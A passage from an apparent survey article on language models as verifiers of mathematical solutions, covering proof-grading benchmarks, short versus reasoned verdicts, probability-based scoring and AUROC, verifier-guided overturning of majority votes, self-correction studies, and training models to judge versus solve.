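| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2026 | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | 81.0% | 81.8% |

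None of the newer models beat GPT-5's score from a year earlier, but the two studies used different prompts and settings, so this does not show that judging has stopped improving. With only 42 correct solutions, each score also has a margin of error of about 5 points. Disagreement among human graders may leave little room for improvement above 90%.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also made a new test of 200 proofs, with labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A model wrote each step in ordinary language and in Lean's language, and the verifiers saw only the ordinary version. The four newer models labelled every step correctly in 72–80% of the proofs, and there were 26 proofs on which all four made mistakes. But some of the labels are doubtful. Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample of 30 steps from each of the two most common kinds of error and judged 13 in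 each sample to be sound, often because only the formal version had failed.

A reference solution may help as much as a newer model. On IMO-GradingBench, Claude Fable 5.1 had a balanced accuracy of 85.4% without a reference solution. GPT-OSS-120B, a much cheaper model from 2025, reached about 85% with one in Grayzel's test. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Grayzel counted 6 marks out of 7 as a pass, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues required full marks.

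## One-word verdicts and reasoned verdicts

A verifier can reply with a single word or reason before giving its verdict. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) compared the two approaches using 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families.

These judges saw the reference answer and were told to compare the candidate's final answer with it and ignore the reasoning. Much of their task was therefore matching, and their scores are not comparable with those of verifiers that have no reference. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference, eleven of the twelve models they tested lost between 5.6 and 19 points of accuracy.

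Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 32,412 problems, giving 64,824 candidate answers to judge. The problems came from three mathematics datasets and five multiple-choice datasets, two on science and three on what the researchers call general reasoning. Thirteen judges gave one verdict in at most ten tokens and another with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Three other models did not take the ten-token test because they always reason at length and would have run out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

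Phi-4 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.55%, using short verdicts. About 68% of the candidates were correct, so accepting all of them would have scored about 68%.

### Differences between mathematics and general reasoning

Short verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges, while reasoned verdicts were more accurate on general tasks for 8 of the 13. The table shows six of the judges, and its averages weight the three datasets in each domain equally.

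| Judge | Mathematics, short | Mathematics, reasoned | General, short | General, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 67.0% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3% | 91.9% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| Accepting everything | 74.0% | 74.0% | 64.9% | 64.9% |

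Laddha and colleagues conclude that the type of task determines whether reasoning helps. The judge's ability matters too. The five judges that reasoning helped on mathematics all have 3 billion parameters or fewer. On general tasks, reasoning mostly helped judges whose short verdicts were poor. The three judges with the best short verdicts on those tasks were Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and reasoning changed their scores by less than one point.

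One of the largest changes was on WinoGrande, a set of questions about which of two things a sentence refers to. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.43% to 94.55%. Accepting every answer would have scored about 73%.

Short verdicts also use less output, nearly 800 times less by the researchers' estimate. That estimate is based on the two token limits, so the difference is smaller whenever a reasoned verdict ends before reaching its limit.

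### How a supplied reference could produce this pattern

Laddha and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps on WinoGrande because finding what a word refers to takes several steps. For example, in "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a solver has to work out that "it" is the trophy, but a judge with the reference answer already has that information.

Matching the candidate answer to the reference may have been the harder part. In mathematics, the reference and a correct candidate often end in the same number, which a model can recognise at once. In multiple-choice questions, one may give a letter and the other a number or the option's text. WinoGrande's reference labels are 1 and 2, and the scoring program converts them to A and B. If the judges received the unconverted labels, they had to work out that 1 meant A, which a weaker model may manage only by writing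 it out.

Qwen2.5-7B's results on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, also suggest that it has difficulty matching answers to the reference. About 85% of the candidate answers were correct, but its short verdicts were only 60.8% accurate, so it must have rejected at least 28% of the correct answers even though it had the reference. With reasoning, its accuracy rose to 85.9%.

Reasoning before giving a verdict can make a model less accurate at judging mathematics. When Qwen2.5-3B reasoned first, its judging accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. Laddha and colleagues found that its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The model followed the plausible steps and accepted the conclusion, although it had been told to compare only the final answers.

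*SLMJury* does not test judging without a reference, but *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) provides a partial check. In that study, Llama-3.1-8B gave one-word verdicts on its own GSM8K answers without a reference, and its balanced accuracy was 54.5%. In *SLMJury*, half of the GSM8K answers it judged were its own, and its short verdicts were 97.9% accurate on GSM8K overall. About 82% of its own answers were correct in both studies. Even if every mistake it made in *SLMJury* was accepting one of its own wrong answers, its balanced accuracy on its own answers would still be at least 88%.

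The prompts and sampling settings differed, but the contrast suggests that short verdicts on mathematics were accurate mainly because the judges had the reference. It does not show whether reasoning would help without one. Testing that would require the same judges to give both short and reasoned verdicts on the same candidates, with and without the reference.

Some of the multiple-choice labels may also be wrong. Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 87.3% and 88.0% on ARC-Easy and between 79.2% and 79.7% on HellaSwag, whether their verdicts were one word or reasoned. It is surprising that all three judges stopped at such similar scores when they only had to compare answers. This could happen if the program that extracted the candidates' final answers misread some of them. Wrong labels would also help explain why a majority vote among three judges beat the best single judge by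 at most 0.06 points.

### Sensitivity to instructions and other judges

Laddha and colleagues added instructions telling five of the judges to be, for example, strict or lenient. Neither short verdicts nor reasoned ones were consistently more robust to these instructions. The strict instruction lowered Phi-4-mini's score from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned, but only from 88.2% to 86.9% with short verdicts. The lenient instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 10.2 points with short verdicts, but by only 2.4 with reasoning.

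Letting judges read one another's reasoning did not help either. In the best debate, three copies of Qwen3-4B exchanged reasoned verdicts for up to five rounds and reached 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for the model alone. When the copies disagreed at first, a copy with the right verdict abandoned it in 35–40% of cases.

### Extracting a verdict from text

A program has to extract a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" from each reply before the reply can be scored. The *SLMJury* program first looks for a verdict in the requested format, then for one in bold, and then for phrases such as "the answer is". Next it checks whether the reply starts with "correct" or "incorrect" and looks for sentences that state a conclusion. If all of this fails, it uses the last occurrence of either word in the reply.

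The last rule finds a verdict in most replies, but not always the right one. It has to avoid matching "correct" inside "incorrect", and it could still read "not correct" as an acceptance. It could also count a reply as an acceptance if the reply starts "We must check whether the answer is correct" and is then cut off by a ten-token limit. The share of replies with a readable verdict therefore does not measure how often the program read the verdict correctly.

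*SLMJury* counts unreadable verdicts as wrong, which matters mainly for the smallest models. The last column shows accuracy among readable verdicts only.

| Judge and length | Readable verdicts | Reported accuracy | Accuracy among readable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, short | 94.0% | 43.2% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reasoned | 97.4% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, short | 98.1% | 67.9% | 69.3% |
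| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoned | 95.3% | 76.4% | 80.1% |

Unreadable verdicts explain little of Llama-3.2-1B's poor result. Even when they are excluded, its score is far below the 68% it would get by accepting every answer. For Qwen3-0.6B, excluding them increases the advantage of reasoning from 8.5 to about 10.9 points.

### Reading a verdict as a probability

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Instead of taking only the word the model writes, researchers can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and calculate

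p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, p is 0.75. *Score × Decoder* (2026) ends its prompt with "Verdict:" so that the next token is the verdict, then divides the probability of the "correct" symbol by that of the "incorrect" one. This ratio would be 3 with the numbers above, and it ranks candidates in the same order as p.

The verifier turns p back into a verdict by accepting every candidate whose score p is at least some threshold. Suppose four correct candidates have scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, and four incorrect ones have scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20.

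| Threshold | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 0.85 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.96 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots TPR against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the correct candidate has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 0.81. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the only scores are "accept" and "reject", AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

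Gulati and Wunder compared one-word verdicts with these probabilities for three models judging their own answers without a reference. The last column is derived from AUROC. If J is the largest amount by which the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate at any threshold, AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − J)² / 2, so some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − √((1 − AUROC) / 2).

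| Model and dataset | Balanced accuracy of one-word verdicts | AUROC of p | Balanced accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 70.3% | 0.848 | at least 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 58.2% | 0.873 | at least 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 54.5% | 0.697 | at least 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 60.2% | 0.822 | at least 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 61.4% | 0.848 | at least 72% |
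| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 52.2% | 0.696 | at least 61% |

A poor one-word verdict can therefore come from a badly placed threshold. Finding a better threshold requires candidate answers with known labels, and a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another.

AUROC can also overstate how well a model detects errors. Gulati and Wunder used one answer per problem, so a model can score well just by recognising which problems are hard. They also trained a detector on seven surface features, such as the number of words and digits in a solution. Even when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.80, and on MATH it beat Llama's own probabilities by 0.075.

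Methods with similar AUROCs can also perform differently at the threshold someone uses. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activations while the model judged answers. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the classifier's AUROC was 0.858, slightly below the 0.873 for p. But if people could review only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, they would catch 40.2% of the errors using the classifier and 30.8% using p. The classifier worked less well on unfamiliar data, with a lower AUROC than p in five of six cases after training on the other dataset.

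*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also found explicit verdicts less informative than another signal from the same model. On GSM8K, the probability of "Yes" predicted correctness much less well than how unlikely the candidate solution's text was under the verifier model. Even this second measure had an average AUROC of 0.663.

#### Matching the right tokens

"Yes", "yes" and " yes" with a leading space can be separate tokens, so a program has to add up their probabilities. If it matches words too loosely, it may include the wrong ones. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, 765 tokens match a rule that looks for words starting with "no", including "not" and "November". Some commercial services reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, which may leave out "yes" or "no".

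Gulati and Wunder tested both problems and found little effect. Exact matching changed AUROC by at most 0.0011, and using only the top 20 tokens changed it by less than 0.0001. "Yes" and "no" were nearly always among the most probable tokens, because the prompt asked for one of them. The matching rule could matter more if the prompt allowed other replies.

### Scores with more than two levels

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a graded scale. It compares pairs of recorded attempts at a task by AI agents, so its results concern ranking rather than correct/incorrect verdicts.

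Suppose a model's score for one run has a 60% probability of being 5 and a 40% probability of being 4, and for another run the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The runs tie if each gets its most probable score, which is 5, but their expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9.

In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One run checked the new query's results against the original's, while the other never did this on the original database. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two runs 100 times.

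| Scoring method | Correct run higher | Tie | Faulty run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If coin tosses broke their 88 ties, the most probable scores would favour the correct run 56 times on average. The expected scores did better than that, but they sometimes favoured the faulty run, which the most probable scores never did.

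The 20-level scale uses letters instead of numbers because a number such as 17 may take two tokens. A first token of "1" could then be the score 1 or the start of any number from 10 to 19, so its probability would mix the lowest score with many of the highest ones.

The model analyses both runs before it gives these scores, so the probabilities depend on what it happens to write, and averaging repeated evaluations helps. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through typed commands, averaging 16 evaluations raised the share of pairs ordered correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%.

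Kwok and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised it to 92.1%, so even with a finely graded score, the gain was only about 38% of what was possible. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) says that methods of this kind usually keep no record that would let someone check what the verifier examined.

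## Letting a verdict overturn a majority vote

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is a simpler way to choose among several answers. It picks the most common one and ignores the reasoning, so a correct answer found by one sample loses to a mistake shared by two. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* when a verdict is strong enough evidence to prefer the minority answer.

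They drew four samples per problem from small solvers with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (a 500-problem selection from MATH) and the mathematics part of JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. If all four samples agreed, the system returned their answer. Otherwise it gave a verifier one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and the verifier could approve any number of them. If the verifier approved several answers, the system returned the one among them with the most votes. If it approved only one, the system returned that answer, and if it approved none, the system returned the majority answer.

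The verifier was either the solver itself or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model. Neither could add a new answer. Accuracy would have risen by 6.1 points on GSM8K, 12.4 on MATH-500 and 17.9 on JEEBench if the verifier had always picked a correct answer when the samples contained one.

### How strong the evidence has to be

If an answer is right with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule, a verifier's approval multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*,

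TPR / (1 − TNR).

A verifier with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60% has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 when it approves an answer. If its verdicts don't depend on the answer, the ratio is 1, and approval doesn't change the probability that the answer is correct.

Agrawal and colleagues prefer the minority answer if its odds after approval exceed the majority answer's odds before it. This requires

likelihood ratio > odds of the majority answer / odds of the minority answer.

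They estimated the odds from part of the GSM8K data.

| Votes out of four | Share of such answers that were right | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 51.1% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 3.50 |

Overturning a 3–1 split therefore takes a likelihood ratio above 32.4, calculated from the unrounded odds. In a 2–1–1 split, choosing an answer with one vote over the one with two takes a ratio above 9.7. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

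This criterion is stricter than necessary. Two different answers to these problems cannot both be right, so evidence for the minority answer is also evidence against the majority answer. If the verifier approves wrong minority answers equally often whether or not the majority is right, the likelihood ratio only has to exceed the majority answer's probability of being right divided by the minority answer's. That is 77.8 / 9.7, or about 8, for a 3–1 split and about 5 for a 2–1–1 split.

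### Solvers that check themselves and a stronger verifier

The rates below cover only the problems on which the samples disagreed, while the last column covers all problems.

| Verifier and problems | TPR | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Change from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver itself, GSM8K | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 | −3.3 points |
| Solver itself, MATH-500 | 56.3% | 43.3% | 1.3 | −2.3 points |
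| Solver itself, JEEBench | 44.6% | 42.5% | 1.1 | −2.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, GSM8K | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 | +5.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 | 60.8% | 5.2% | 11.8 | +5.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, JEEBench | 25.0% | 0.5% | 48.9 | +3.5 points |

On GSM8K, a solver's minority answer has a 9.7% probability of being right. This rises to about 15% if the solver approves the answer and to about 84% if gpt-oss-120b does. The solvers' verdicts are too weak to overturn any untied vote, even under the less strict comparison of probabilities.

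The solvers lost accuracy because the system acted on their approvals anyway. On GSM8K, self-checking corrected 18 wrong votes but overturned 57 correct ones. A system that applied the criterion would have ignored the solvers' verdicts except in ties. The loss on JEEBench is small enough to be due to chance.

On MATH-500, the solvers approved about 847 solutions to 601 problems, although the instructions said that at most one solution to each problem could be correct. A verifier that solved each problem again and compared the candidates with its own single answer would have approved at most 601, so the solvers were not simply doing that.

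The likelihood ratio measures how far to trust an approval, but not how often the model gives one. On JEEBench, gpt-oss-120b had its highest ratio but its smallest gain, because it approved only a quarter of the correct answers.

A strong solver also leaves little room to improve on the majority vote. With three solvers of 24 to 72 billion parameters, majority voting reached 96.9% on GSM8K, and always picking a correct sample when there was one would have reached only 99.0%.

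#### Which votes the stronger verifier overturned

Agrawal and colleagues later recalculated the required ratios for each kind of split on each dataset. In the table, "corrected" means a wrong answer became right, and "spoiled" means the reverse. The remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

| Split | Ratio required, GSM8K | Overturned on GSM8K | Ratio required, MATH-500 | Overturned on MATH-500 |
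|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 51.9 | 14 (10 corrected, 2 spoiled) | 27.9 | 5 (5 corrected) |
| 2–1–1 | 6.3 | 25 (24 corrected) | 3.4 | 34 (27 corrected, 1 spoiled) |
| 2–2 | 0.2 | 18 (18 corrected) | 2.2 | 5 (5 corrected) |
| 1–1–1–1 | 0.7 | 9 (9 corrected) | 1.2 | 28 (22 corrected) |

Most of the gain came from ties and weak majorities, where a modest ratio is enough. On 3–1 splits, gpt-oss-120b's ratios on the two datasets, 47.5 and 11.8, were both lower than required, but its verdicts still corrected 15 votes and made two correct ones wrong.

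The researchers point out that the verifier may also reject the majority's solution, which is further evidence for overturning the vote. Counting that rejection as independent evidence would raise the ratios to 351 and 28.5, but both verdicts come from the same reply, so the true figures are lower. The criterion's extra strictness probably also explains part of the success.

### Altered problems with a trap answer

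Majority voting fails when several samples share a mistake. Agrawal and colleagues had a model change one condition in each problem to produce shared mistakes with a known cause. In about half of the altered problems, the method that solved the original gives a wrong answer. The researchers recorded this answer as the *trap*. In the others, the old method still works but gives a new answer. These problems act as a control, since a solver might do worse on any altered problem.

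One GSM8K problem was changed to make a comparison with the distance Brian covers in one day instead of seven. The original method still gives 35, but the right answer is now 245.

On GSM8K, majority voting was right on 90.6% of the original problems, 79.1% of the trap problems and 93.6% of the controls. On MATH-500, the figures were 57.6%, 43.9% and 66.5%. The solvers therefore had trouble with the misleading method rather than with altered problems in general. But the trap itself accounted for only 25 of the 62 wrong votes on GSM8K's trap problems and about one in six of those on MATH-500's. On JEEBench, accuracy was nearly the same for all three groups.

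In another altered problem, Sara earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. For x mowings, where x is at least 4, she earns 4(x − 4) dollars. The trap solution used 4x, which wrongly includes the first four mowings. When the solver checked this solution, it copied the condition word for word, marked 4x as matching it and approved the solution.

In 83% of 41 self-checks on trap problems in the development data, the solver discussed the changed condition but still approved the solution that misused it. Pointing a verifier to the right sentence is therefore not enough, because it may still apply that sentence wrongly.

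### Earlier failures of self-correction

Self-checking also lowered accuracy in a well-known earlier study. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

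Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction used the reference answers to decide when to stop revising, so their systems never changed a correct answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the reference answers were used this way, but fell to 74.7% without them.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. But these models judged and rewrote answers in the same process, and a request to look for problems may lead a model to change a correct answer. The solvers that Agrawal and colleagues tested wrote no new answers and could approve the existing majority, so their losses are more direct evidence of poor judging.

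Newer models can correct themselves on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logical formulas, where checking an answer is easy. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On hard multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, only two of the five models improved significantly.

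In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) examined 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy for 10 of the 28 tested on GSM8K. If a is the accuracy before revision, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × share of wrong answers corrected − a × share of right answers spoiled.

A model that starts at 95% accuracy and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones has to correct 38% of its wrong answers to break even. Like the criterion for overturning a vote, this requirement is stricter when the existing answer is more likely to be right.

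In Zhang's study, Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. The same model solved about 82% of GSM8K in the studies by Laddha and colleagues and by Gulati and Wunder, so the gain probably came from revising an unusually poor first attempt.

### Checklists and free-form judging

The verifiers in Agrawal and colleagues' main experiment had to fill in a checklist before giving a verdict. For each solution, they quoted every fact from the problem that the method relied on and marked whether the solution used it as stated. They also listed the conditions the method required and marked whether each one held. Then they located the first step where the solutions diverged. The researchers expected the checklist to make verifiers examine the problem instead of rewarding fluent text.

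For comparison, gpt-oss-120b was given the same solutions and asked to work out which one, if any, was correct and to explain its choice in its own words. This free-form version did better on all three datasets.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b with the checklist | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
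| Perfect choice among the samples | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The free-form version also used fewer tokens. On JEEBench, it added 69% to the tokens used for sampling, while the checklist added 100%. The GSM8K difference is small and comes from only seven problems that one method got right and the other got wrong.

The checklist did worse because it often led the verifier to reject every solution. This happened on 72 of the 303 GSM8K problems where the samples disagreed, and on 612 of the 694 such problems in JEEBench. When the checklist did single out one answer on GSM8K or MATH-500, the free-form version almost always picked the same one. Allowing an approved solution one negative mark changed nothing, because approved solutions almost never had any.

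Agrawal and colleagues could not explain why the verifier rejected so many correct answers. The reason may be that the two prompts set different criteria. With the checklist, the verifier could approve a solution only if all of it was sound, whereas with the free-form prompt it had to pick the correct solution. If a small solver reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, the verifier would have to reject the solution under the checklist but could still select it for its answer under the free-form prompt. Reading the correct answers that were rejected under the checklist could test this explanation.

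*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) supports the idea that the content of a judge's checks matters more than their format. With six handwritten checks, its judges accepted 95.8% of correct reports when the checks were a yes/no list and 97.9% when they were a paragraph, and caught every flaw both ways. With a model-generated checklist, they accepted at most 4.2% of correct reports, mostly because the checklist required things the reports did not have to contain. Without any checks, they accepted every correct report, but also at least 75% of the reports that had missed a finding.

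A checklist can still help explain errors. On GSM8K, Agrawal and colleagues' verifier listed a misused fact as the cause of the error for 75.6% of trap answers, where this was the known cause, compared with 55.7% of wrong answers to problems without a trap. There was no clear difference on the other two datasets.

### Whether the gain comes from checking or solving

gpt-oss-120b differs from the solvers in size, model family and training to reason at length, so the experiment cannot show which of these made its verdicts better. A single strong verifier may not be necessary either. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap* beat majority voting by combining many weak verifiers. In principle, eight independent approvals with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 give a combined ratio of 43, enough to overturn a 3–1 split. Repeated verdicts from one model would add much less, because they share mistakes.

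Agrawal and colleagues also never measured how well gpt-oss-120b solves the original problems by itself. The gain could therefore come from its skill at solving rather than checking. A verifier that only solves each problem and compares answers has a likelihood ratio of

p / [(1 − p)q],

in the notation of the solve-and-compare baseline. With a solving accuracy p of 0.9 and a rate of repeated mistakes q of 0.2, the ratio is 45, close to the 47.5 measured on GSM8K.

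Chen and colleagues found a related pattern when they let judges decide which changes to an AI system's instructions to keep. Judges that solved too few problems themselves accepted changes that made the system worse. A judge that solved enough problems accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected too many useful ones.

Agrawal and colleagues' method of altering problems gives some indication of how well gpt-oss-120b can solve them. They accepted an altered problem only if gpt-oss-120b and another model each found the expected answer without seeing it. The first altered version passed for 182 of 200 GSM8K problems, 216 of 250 MATH-500 problems and 155 of 200 JEEBench problems. So gpt-oss-120b must have solved at least 91%, 86.4% and 77.5% of these first versions.

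On JEEBench, choosing among the small solvers' answers reached only 36.7%, and even a perfect choice would have reached only 41.8%. The original problems were about as hard for the small solvers as the altered ones, so gpt-oss-120b would probably have done much better by answering them itself. The expected answers came from a model, so a mistake shared by all three models could slightly inflate these figures.

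Other tests give mixed evidence. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved all but five of the MATH-500 problems at least once in four attempts. Agrawal and colleagues' solvers did so for only 70.1% of the original MATH-500 problems they attempted. But *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports 88% for gpt-oss-120b on GSM8K under different settings, below the 95.1% that free-form judging reached on the original problems.

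## Training a model to judge and testing whether it solves

Most of the experiments described so far compare models with one another. Even a perfect correlation between solving and judging scores would not show that the two are one ability, because larger models trained on more data tend to be better at most things, including skills as different as spelling and arithmetic. A weak correlation would not show that the abilities are separate either, because a strong solver can score badly as a judge by being too strict, as GPT-5.5 did on proofs.

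Training gives a more direct test. Researchers reward a model only for solving or only for judging, then measure whether it has improved at the other task. Because they compare copies of the same model, differences in size and original training data can't explain the result. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a model to find final answers, it became slightly worse at judging proofs. However, they used different kinds of problem for the two tasks, and they didn't test whether training a model to judge affects how well it solves.

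### Rewarding answers and rewarding verdicts

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model to solve mathematics problems with final answers affects its judging, and how training it to judge affects its solving. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each to solve and another to judge.

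| | Copy trained to solve | Copy trained to judge |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | A problem | A problem and a solution it wrote earlier |
| What it writes | Reasoning and an answer | Reasoning and a verdict |
| What earns a reward | The answer matches the reference | The verdict matches whether the solution's answer is right |

Both copies trained for 1,000 steps on the same set of about 17,000 problems. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt, here eight, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

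At each step, the judging copy first wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, without any reward for getting them right. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. The researchers dropped every problem that the model had got wrong all eight times, then kept 128 solutions for judging, half of them correct and half incorrect.

The table gives average solving accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the accuracy of verdicts on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

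| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Verdicts, untrained | Verdicts, trained to solve | Verdicts, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The judging copies solved about as many problems as the solving copies, although training had never rewarded them for an answer. They also wrote less. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem after judging training and 4,458 after solving training.

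Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve judging. The verdict scores support the second claim only for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, training on solving raised verdict accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training on judging. These are plain accuracies, so if the test had unequal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, they could also have changed because the models became more or less strict.

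The first half is hard to assess because the main comparison leaves out how well the untrained models solved the problems, so matching the solving copy could mean a large gain or almost none. The researchers give majority-vote results for the 1.5B model on four of the tests. These average 23.1% before training, 23.4% after solving training and 25.1% after judging training. By this measure, solving training added only 0.3 points, which made it easy to match. The small gain could also explain why the solving copy's verdicts hardly changed.

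The length limit may also have lowered the solving copies' scores. On AIME24, the 7B solving copy averaged 7,053 tokens per problem with a limit of 10,240, so some of its attempts probably ended before it reached an answer. Longer reasoning still helped on AIME25, where the solving copy scored 18.1% and the judging copy scored 11.7%.

### A verifier that cannot solve

A model can learn to judge answers without getting any better at solving problems. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still almost never produce a correct answer.

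Their judge writes no verdict. It scores an answer y to a problem x by how much training has raised the probability that the model would write y:

score = β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the probability after training, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. To give an answer a higher score, the model must become more likely to write it. Some researchers had therefore suggested that such a judge must also learn to solve problems, and that this makes it less accurate than a judge with a separate output for scores.

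The theorem shows that a model can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one even if its total probability of writing a correct answer rises by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). This factor is the same for every problem.

One way to see this is to multiply the probability of each correct answer by that factor, leave the wrong answers alone, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rescaling shifts all the scores for a problem equally, so correct answers still score exactly δ more than wrong ones. If the factor is 100 and the model originally had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, it now ranks answers perfectly but still has only about a one-in-ten-million chance of writing a correct one.

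The constant factor can be large: with β = 0.01, a margin of 0.1 allows a factor of about 22,000. But any margin above zero is enough to rank the answers correctly, so the factor can also be close to 1. The theorem establishes only that such a model can exist, not whether ordinary training would produce one.

#### The Hamiltonian cycle test

Razin and colleagues used the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is much easier to check than to find. Checking it means looking up whether each step follows a connection, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every network.

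The researchers generated networks of ten points, each with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. For each network, they paired an order of the points that formed such a cycle with one that did not. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these pairs to score the valid order higher.

On 200 new networks, the model ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a version with a separate output for scores. When it had to write a route itself, it produced no valid routes in one attempt at each of the 1,200 networks, including the 1,000 whose valid routes it had seen in training. This puts its success rate below about 0.25%.

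The judging part may have been fairly easy. The networks contained about 17 of the 45 possible connections on average, so a route through the points in random order would use a missing connection in about six of its ten steps. If the invalid routes were random, a rough count of missing connections would be enough to rank most pairs. Routes with only one missing connection would be a harder test.

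### Why training on verdicts might still help solving

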